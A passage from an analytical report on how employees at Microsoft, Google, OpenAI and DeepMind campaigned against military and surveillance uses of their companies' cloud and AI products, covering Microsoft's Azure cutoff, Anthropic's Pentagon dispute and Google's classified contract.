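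How much Microsoft's executives knew is disputed. Company documents described the partnership as "an incredibly powerful brand moment" and forecast hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue over five years. Microsoft said that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting, that the work concerned cybersecurity, and that it had not known about the surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source thought the managers in Israel could have guessed about the surveillance, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

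After publication, the Israeli army told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and had not done so before. Microsoft's findings seven weeks later contradicted at least part of this.

### What Microsoft cut and what it kept

On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling. The protests escalated during the review. Current and former employees set up an encampment at headquarters, where police arrested 18 people, and on 26 August a group occupied Brad Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed four workers over these protests. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had also asked the FBI for help in tracking the protesters and had flagged internal emails containing words like "Gaza".

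On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the defence ministry. The lawyers had examined Microsoft's financial records, documents and messages, but not the customer's files. They had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

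Smith wrote that Microsoft had refused for more than two decades to help with the mass surveillance of civilians, and that its standard terms of service already prohibited it. The company later said explicitly that some of the ministry's use had broken those terms, in a response to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*.

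Smith also wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides what to sell. In 2018 he had argued that Microsoft should not withhold technology from the US military, citing the democratic authority of governments. He could reasonably distinguish a company's duties to its own country from its dealings with a foreign customer, but his new argument was close to the one employees had made against him over HoloLens.

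Microsoft continued most of the business, including protecting Israel's networks against attack and supplying the defence ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. Investor Advocates for Social Justice counts at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military. Microsoft has never published a list of what it disabled, as Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* pointed out in May 2026.

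The September decision counts as a changed project. Campaigners had asked Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, but it ended only a small part.

### Why Microsoft acted

Microsoft almost certainly would not have opened its second investigation without the Guardian's report. Its first, which followed a year of protest and several damaging articles, had cleared the company. It opened the second nine days after the Guardian named a unit, a type of data and a location. Smith thanked the newspaper and said some of its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its promises to customers. Companies prefer not to credit protesters, but the timing supports his account.

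Microsoft announced the review before the encampment and the occupation of Smith's office, so neither can have caused it. They may have affected how quickly the company acted on the findings, or how much it said in public. Smith's message to staff about the decision began by acknowledging how many of them cared, so he evidently thought he needed to satisfy them.

Employees may have had their largest influence as sources for the press. The reporters relied on people inside Microsoft and on internal documents, as reporters covering Maven and Dragonfly had relied on Google's staff. Nobody has said publicly whether these sources were connected to No Azure for Apartheid. The campaigners had at least made the subject familiar inside the company, and employees had been warning managers about the same risks since 2024.

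Investors had less influence on Microsoft's decision to cut the services. In July 2025, 60 shareholders asked the company to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI, but they held about $80 million of shares in a company worth more than $3 trillion. A similar proposal won over 26% of the vote at the annual meeting that December, which is a lot for a proposal that management opposes. Microsoft had cut the services by then, so the vote could have influenced the decision only if executives expected it.

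European law is a more plausible influence, though most of the evidence is indirect. Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws on corporate human rights checks could lead to orders restricting cloud services, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. The risk was greater for Microsoft than for its rivals because it kept so much of the data on Dutch servers, and Smith mentioned storage in the Netherlands. Yet Microsoft had accepted this risk for more than three years, and the best-known complaint, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to Ireland's data protection regulator, did not come until December 2025. Legal risk probably became pressing only after the Guardian made the storage public, because Microsoft could no longer say it did not know.

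The concession also cost Microsoft little, at most some tens of millions of dollars a year, and the company kept the rest of its business with the ministry. Fear of setting a precedent had deterred managers from dropping the immigration contracts, but enforcing an existing rule against one customer does not commit a company to anything new.

I would put the employees' part in the decision as real but secondary.

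The employees' campaign would probably have kept prompting reviews that found nothing without the newspaper's evidence. Microsoft might still have acted on that evidence if employees had not campaigned, but more slowly and with less explanation.

The two cases differ in several ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

| | Google and Amazon (Nimbus) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
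| Power to cut off a military user | Reportedly given up in the contract | Kept in the standard terms |
| Location of the data | Israel | Largely the Netherlands |
| Public evidence of misuse | Mostly about what the tools could do | A named unit and its stored phone calls |
| Outcome | No change | Project changed |

Better evidence alone would not have let Google employees repeat the Microsoft campaign's success. Even if a reporter had traced a similar archive to Google's servers, the leaked terms would have barred the company from suspending service to the unit responsible. EFF wrote to Google and Amazon again after Microsoft's decision, and neither gave a substantive answer.

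### What has happened since

In spring 2026, investigators from Microsoft's headquarters visited its Israeli subsidiary to find out whether it had been open about how the defence ministry was using Azure, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Alon Haimovich, the subsidiary's head, left in May, along with several managers responsible for governance, and Microsoft France took over temporarily. Microsoft announced only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised his record. No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to cover up its actions, The National (2026) reported.

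In June Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it handles employees' security clearances abroad, regular policy reviews, and clearer guidance for staff. It had also opened a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. These are new procedures for applying its rules and do not add limits on what it sells.

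The reporting channel addresses employees' long-standing complaint that they had no safe way to raise concerns about a customer. Whether it works will depend on what employees can see. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) stressed that Microsoft's lawyers never looked at the stored files, and an engineer who reports a suspicion will usually know even less than they did. A shareholder group, whose proposal was published by IPJC (2026), made the related criticism that the misuse was discovered by the Guardian rather than through Microsoft's own human rights checks.

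In August 2026, a year after the encampment, organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Microsoft shareholders holding more than $300 million of stock, almost four times as much as the year before, have put another proposal on human rights checks to a vote on 8 December 2026.

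The cut has lasted over a year, but it probably did not end the surveillance. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Other defence units have since shifted much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to Globes, and the ministry expects to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for desktop software. Amazon and Google have both agreed not to cut off the Israeli military.

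## OpenAI and Google staff in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, early 2026

Israel's Nimbus contract reportedly bars Google and Amazon from restricting how the Israeli government uses their clouds. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put a similar term into its contracts with AI companies, allowing the military "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the US government tried to exclude it from federal business. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google sided with their competitor and asked their managers to refuse too. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon a day later, then revised it after a weekend of criticism.

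### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the military's classified networks. Its contract explicitly prohibited domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without a human in the decision chain, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) describes a supplier's right to negotiate limits on the government's use of its product as "basic procurement law." An "any lawful use" clause would have removed both prohibitions, leaving the law as the only limit on the military's use of Claude.

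Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thought the law had a gap because it lets the government buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI. He said this "was just never useful before the era of AI".

Defence officials denied planning mass surveillance or a rapid move to autonomous weapons. They objected to a private company deciding how an elected government could use AI for national security, especially during a technological race with China. They also doubted that they could rely on Anthropic. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, wrote that an Anthropic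 executive's questions had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the government needs for national defence. He also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was essential to the military and the second that it was a danger.

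Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the ban as covering business "even if unrelated to the military". On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

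On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon's first designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation and struck it down. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon did not need to show bad motive on Anthropic's part, and that it had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term rather than for its opinions on AI. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down during a military operation.

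Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still pending in November, and the second designation remained in force.

### Two letters and a court brief

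In the first appeal by Google employees, more than 100 of its AI staff wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. They asked Google to apply the same two limits to its own model, Gemini. The *New York Times* reported the letter, and The Decoder summarised it in *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*.

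The second letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", brought together employees of the rival companies Google and OpenAI. It said the Pentagon was negotiating with both for what Anthropic had refused, and was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". It said this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", and asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

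On the evening of Thursday 26 February, the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. On Friday it had over 450 in total. By Saturday, 573 people at Google and 93 at OpenAI had signed, according to the blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). By 10 March the total was nearly 900.

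The open letter's organisers said they did not belong to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, and had verified every signer as a current employee. Signers could choose whether to publish their names, and about half had done so on Friday, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Anonymity protected signers who feared for their jobs, but outsiders had to trust the organisers that the unnamed half were current employees.

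Saturday's signers made up roughly 1% of OpenAI's staff and 0.3% of the staff at Google's parent company, compared with the 5% of Google's full-time employees who signed the Maven letter. But the Maven campaign had months to collect signatures, while this one had collected most of its signatures in about three days.

The joint letter was an attempt to deal with substitution. A manager who would like to refuse a contract has little reason to do so if he or she expects a rival to take it, as Palantir took over Maven. If Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon would have had trouble replacing Claude. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard, but its model, Grok, was not seen as a complete alternative. However, employees could only tell each other their own positions and could not make promises on behalf of their managers, who were negotiating with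 the Pentagon separately.

Other technology workers connected the dispute to older campaigns. In a letter, they asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and be open about their contracts with the immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

Anthropic filed its two lawsuits on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders to a case offer the court their arguments. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness".

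The brief challenged the signers' employers less than the letters had, because it criticised the government and asked nothing of Google or OpenAI. OpenAI had already told the government that it opposed the designation, and Microsoft (2026) filed a separate brief supporting Anthropic. The employees' brief probably had little influence on Lin's decision. She pointed to the government's own behaviour, writing that the Pentagon's continued attempts to work with Anthropic after the designation were not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

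### OpenAI from 26 February to 7 March

On Thursday evening, while employees were signing the joint letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent a memo to staff. He wrote that the company had long believed AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry". But he said he would seek a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. The contract would cover any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. That wording already suggested that OpenAI would rely on the law and on technical limits, whereas Anthropic had insisted on its own prohibitions.

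The letter probably did not prompt the memo. Altman mentioned meetings on the subject in the previous couple of days, and OpenAI had been expanding its Pentagon work for some time. Contract papers the government released to The Intercept include a document about an expanded agreement that both sides signed on 6 February.

On Friday Altman told CNBC that he did not think the Pentagon should be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act. That evening, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Altman later said, apparently with Amodei in mind, that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

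OpenAI defended itself on Saturday by publishing part of the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, said the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's". OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic.

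Unconvinced users of X and Reddit urged each other to delete ChatGPT, and Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X. Two OpenAI researchers, one of whom worked on AI alignment, criticised the deal publicly, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*.

Altman then went back to Michael and asked to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March he told employees, in a post he later shared publicly, that the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said he had been trying to calm the dispute, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on new wording about surveillance but had not yet signed it.

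At a staff meeting on Tuesday, Altman said that Hegseth would have final authority over how the Pentagon used the technology. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but she now told a questioner on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned on Saturday 7 March. She wrote that AI had "an important role in national security", but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". News reports called her the head of robotics, but OpenAI said she was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division and had not led robotics engineering, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over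 military deal* (2026). She resigned five days after Altman announced the new wording, so her resignation cannot have caused the revision.

### What changed in the contract

OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract, which leave the main permission unchanged and tighten the limits on surveillance.

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Terms announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
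| Surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data |
| Intelligence agencies | No exclusion in the published terms | The Pentagon's agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |
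| Technical safeguards | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff | Unchanged |

The main improvement was the reference to commercial data. The first version mentioned only "private information", which might not have covered location records or browsing histories bought from data brokers. Samir Jain, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2026) that the government could lawfully buy such data in bulk, analyse it with AI and "end up, in effect, engaging in mass surveillance". EFF had complained that "unconstrained" was one of several "weasel words" that could let the Pentagon agree to limits that would not restrict it in practice.

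The new version raised a similar problem, because it prohibited only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. American agencies have long held that they may lawfully collect Americans' communications while watching foreigners, a practice known as incidental collection. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance". He also doubted that the contract really excluded the NSA. Carson was not a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic.

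Alan Rozenshtein, who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, thought only publishing the contract would settle the matter. He told The Intercept, in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), that OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake", or might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon. An article in the legal publication Lawfare noted that OpenAI had not even said what type of contract it was. The article argued that the published wording mattered less than the conditions under which OpenAI had negotiated, since a supplier that starts from "any lawful use" has to justify every form of oversight it asks for.

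OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counters that contracts do not usually work that way and that the Pentagon can change its own policies at will. This matters most for autonomous weapons, because the contract requires human control only where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires it. If a policy allowed a weapon to act alone, the clause would add no limit.

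OpenAI's better argument is that it keeps the models in its own cloud, where it can run software that blocks prohibited requests, and that an autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself. Software can block a request immediately, whereas a lawsuit over a broken contract clause could take years and might involve classified evidence. But Anthropic's government version of Claude also had monitoring software that could block requests, and the appeals court has since made such safeguards riskier for suppliers to use. The majority counted Anthropic's ability to change how its model behaves as a reason for the Pentagon to exclude the company. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

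The Pentagon also seems to have wanted a model that refused fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the phrase came from a draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The government blacked out the entire corresponding section of the 27 February contract.

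This case counts as a changed project on the outcome scale. The Pentagon accepted a narrower permission for surveillance than it had first obtained, but it kept the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had rejected.

### Staff, customers and critics

OpenAI had reason to worry about both its employees and its customers. Altman apologised to staff first and held a meeting for them the next day. But he said the deal had "looked" sloppy, which suggests he was thinking about the company's reputation, and he soon repeated the apology in public. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users, according to the Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'*, and they could cancel much more easily than an employee could resign. It's unclear how many users cancelled, so the threat of losing customers may have mattered more than the actual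 losses.

Judging by the content of the revision, Altman was probably responding mainly to the public argument. Employees had given equal weight to surveillance and autonomous weapons in their letter, but OpenAI changed only the terms on surveillance. The new terms also covered the purchase of commercial data, which the letter did not mention but Amodei and outside lawyers had been discussing publicly. OpenAI's own researchers may have raised the same point in private, but the public criticism was probably enough to make Altman act without them. The employees most likely had a small effect on the revision.

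The Pentagon was also willing to accept the new wording because it needed OpenAI, having just banned the AI company it relied on for classified work. It gave up little, since officials had always denied planning mass surveillance. One of them told Axios that the addition showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI could perhaps have won more by refusing to sign on Friday, as the employees had wanted.

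The letter failed in its larger aim, since OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon the next day and Google later signed a classified contract of its own. Its wording may have made this easier. The signers asked managers to refuse two uses of the technology, and OpenAI could say it had done so because its contract mentioned both. They did not ask managers to reject the "any lawful use" clause, over which Anthropic's talks had failed. The Maven signers, by contrast, had asked Google to cancel a particular contract, so everyone could see whether it complied.

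### Support for managers who had already refused

Anthropic's managers had taken the position that employees elsewhere were asking for. The joint letter was a response to their refusal, so outside support did not cause it. Supporters could at most help Anthropic maintain its refusal by making it less damaging to the company.

Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before its stock market flotation. Public praise and a court brief could do little to recover the lost business. Anthropic would have benefited far more if OpenAI and Google had declined to replace it, but employees could achieve that only by persuading their own managers.

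Supporting another company is also safer for employees than opposing their own. Dean signed the court brief and remained Google's chief scientist, whereas Google had dismissed dozens of people after the Nimbus sit-ins. The number of prominent signatories is therefore weak evidence of how many would have opposed a Google contract if doing so put their careers at some risk.

When managers refuse, the government has to deal with the company itself. The government responded more harshly to Anthropic in 2026 than to Google in 2018, partly because Google only let a contract end, while Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military on its own terms. But the appeals court's reading of the law applies to other contractors too. Anthropic argued in its October petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C.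 Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Unless the full court disagrees, employees who want firm limits in a military contract are asking their managers to risk a designation that Google did not risk when it gave up Maven.

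## Google's classified Pentagon contract and the DeepMind union campaign, 2025–2026

In April 2026, Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. More than 600 employees asked it to refuse, and Google signed the contract the same day. A year earlier, it had removed the pledge against weapons work that it adopted after the Maven protest. Several employees have since resigned over the contract, and others at DeepMind in London are trying to form a union so that they can refuse military work without leaving.

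### The weapons pledge Google removed

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 AI Principles, which had a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". The new text has no such section and promotes AI for national security, among other fields, according to *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*.

| Subject | 2018 wording | 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
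| Weapons | None whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | No specific exclusion |
| Surveillance | None "violating internationally accepted norms" | No specific exclusion |
| Weighing harm | Benefits must substantially outweigh the risks | Much the same test |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose violates widely accepted principles | Human oversight and checks to "align with" those principles |

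Google weighed benefits against risks under both versions of its AI principles, but the 2018 version also ruled out weapons regardless of their benefits. Since 2025, managers have been able to approve a weapon if they conclude that it would do much more good than harm.

In the announcement, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his co-author cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Hassabis said in a later interview that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He also insisted, "Nothing's changed about our principles", saying that Google had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the harm.

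He was right about the test, but Google had also dropped its list of excluded uses, so it is hard to accept that nothing had changed. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind over the Pentagon contract, objected in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis had made a better argument when explaining why DeepMind gave up on a binding safety charter. He said that a company writing strict rules years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. The 2018 pledge partly supports his argument, since it might not have ruled out even Maven. But Google could have revised its limit on weapons instead of removing it.

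### The letter of April 2026

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service built on Gemini, in December 2025. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents for the Pentagon's three million personnel to use on unclassified systems, and classified networks were the next step. In January the Pentagon had given AI suppliers until 8 July to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

On 27 April, more than 600 employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. About a third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Quartz (2026) reported that the letter also called for Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

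The employees' main argument was that Google could not monitor how its models were used on classified networks. When an ordinary customer uses Gemini, the request travels to Google's computers, where the company can check it and refuse. On an air-gapped classified network, Google's staff cannot see what users ask, what the model answers or what anyone does as a result, so any limit on use depends on the customer's willingness to keep it. The employees wrote that misuse could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" and concluded that Google could rule it out only by refusing the work. By 2026 Google was taking its most capable models to the kind of network that the Group of Nine engineers had refused to support in 2018.

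The employees may have overstated the technical problem. OpenAI says its own contract lets it run safety software and keep security-cleared staff involved, so a supplier can at least ask for some oversight on a classified network. The organisers replied that Pentagon policy forbids outsiders from imposing controls on the department's AI systems. If so, Google would have needed an exception from the Pentagon.

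Their demand that Google refuse classified contracts was easier to check than the one in February's joint letter with OpenAI staff, because managers could not sign such a contract and still say they had complied. This clarity meant asking for more than some of the signers wanted. Turner thought Google should accept some classified contracts, but he signed because he preferred a complete ban to no limit.

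Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. on the day of the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Managers had almost certainly decided before the letter arrived. About 1,000 employees eventually signed it, roughly 0.5% of the workforce and a tenth of the share that had signed the Maven letter.

### The reported terms

Google has not published the contract, which amended an existing agreement. The Information, a technology news site, obtained details from a person familiar with it, and Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed them:

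- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The two sides agree that the AI is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, and "should not be used for" either.
- Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions by the government.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

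Lawyers focused on the words "should not". Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass surveillance, and that Google's gave no such guarantee. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so the unpublished terms might weaken its assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

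The duty to adjust filters may matter more than the missing guarantee. Suppose an analyst asks Gemini to compile files on everyone who attended a demonstration, and the model refuses. Google cannot see the network, so that refusal is the only practical obstacle to a use both sides say should not happen. If government lawyers consider the request lawful, the Pentagon can ask Google to adjust the filter, and Bullock reads the contract as requiring Google to comply.

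### Google's case for signing

Google defended the contract partly by presenting it as limited. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company was providing API access to its commercial models, "with industry-standard practices and terms", and called this a responsible way to support national security. Google also said it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon has said it has no interest in either.

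Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote to staff the day after the signing but did not confirm that the contract existed. "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026). He argued that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (The Verge Today, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026).

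In February, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had advanced. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. No staff campaign against the project is known. As with Dragonfly, a few reviewers with authority over a particular product may have had more effect than hundreds of employees signing their names in protest.

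Managers apparently distinguished between building a weapon and selling a general-purpose tool, as they had in 2018. That distinction is reasonable when a supplier knows roughly what the customer is doing. Reviewers could reject the drone project because they knew what it was for, but they have no specific use to examine when a customer may use Gemini for any lawful purpose. Turner also thought the phrase "API access" was misleading. He guessed that Google would install servers inside the military's own isolated computing centre, where the company could not see the requests. Google has not said how it set up the access.

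### Alex Turner's attempt from inside

Turner's account describes in unusual detail how he tried to change Google from within before leaving. He began in January 2026, after federal officers killed Alex Pretti, a US citizen, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to immigration agencies. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic a few weeks later, he shifted his efforts to stopping a similar contract at Google.

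He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but would struggle without the few people on whom Gemini depended. He settled on one of them, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had publicly criticised the immigration agency ICE, and in 2018 he had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

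Turner chose not to rely on a group of senior people because he thought managers could break it up by offering a few of them large retention bonuses. The others would no longer know who was still committed, and each would conclude that leaving alone was pointless. Relying on one person whose departure would be a disaster for the company avoids this problem, but the plan fails if that person declines.

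In February, at Dean's suggestion, Turner emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, who ran the cloud division. None replied. He then organised the staff petition to Dean. He counts about 250 signatures, while early press reports put the number at more than 100. He found some signers by noting who had reacted with a heart to his posts in DeepMind's internal discussion channel. In March he helped recruit Dean and other colleagues to sign the court brief supporting Anthropic.

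He also spent his holidays writing a 25-page framework that Google could offer the Pentagon in place of "all lawful use". It set two limits:

- Nobody could use Google's AI in a system that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human control over each attack. Missile defence was exempt.
- Nobody could use it to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already specific subjects of an investigation.

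If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memoranda behind each intended use and decline any use that broke Google's limits. A seven-member review body under the chief scientist, with two seats for the cloud division, would advise on contracts and could delay each one by no more than ten days. Managers could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose that they had. Turner expected this disclosure to discourage bad contracts rather than prevent them.

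Dean met Turner for lunch on 17 March and did not take up the idea of leading the review body. In April Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. Members of their teams liked it but told Turner he would not hear back for months. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" contract. He learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that Google had signed one.

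Turner resigned and published his account in July. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also left because of the contract, saying that "management has lost its moral compass".

Turner's account has gaps, as he acknowledges. He does not describe private conversations in detail, so readers cannot check his impressions of them. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a threat would have produced at least one binding limit. Dean may instead have argued hard and lost. The Pentagon would probably have rejected the framework in any case, as Turner accepts, but he says Google could then have declined the deal.

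Turner's campaign may have affected the Pentagon's view of Google. The *New York Times* reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven in 2018 after employees protested, and because its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. The officials feared that Google might back out again. Their doubts could have slowed the talks, though they could also have made Google more eager to show that it was dependable. There are no reports that Turner's campaign changed the contract's terms.

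While he worked at Google, Turner refused to speak to reporters, even off the record, because he wanted to persuade managers from within. After he left, he could publish his framework, his messages and a timeline. The public learned a good deal about how Google had made the decision because he left, but the company's internal critics lost one of their best organisers.

### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime gag

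Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently. She grew uneasy as she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. The day after Google's Pentagon contract became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October, objecting to technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Another DeepMind researcher resigned that month over military work.

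Liguori then published her employment contract, which included a non-disparagement clause that barred her from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of her life. She said she had found no other leading AI laboratory with such a restrictive clause. Colleagues in Britain found the same wording in their own contracts and protested that it could also silence warnings about the risks of AI.

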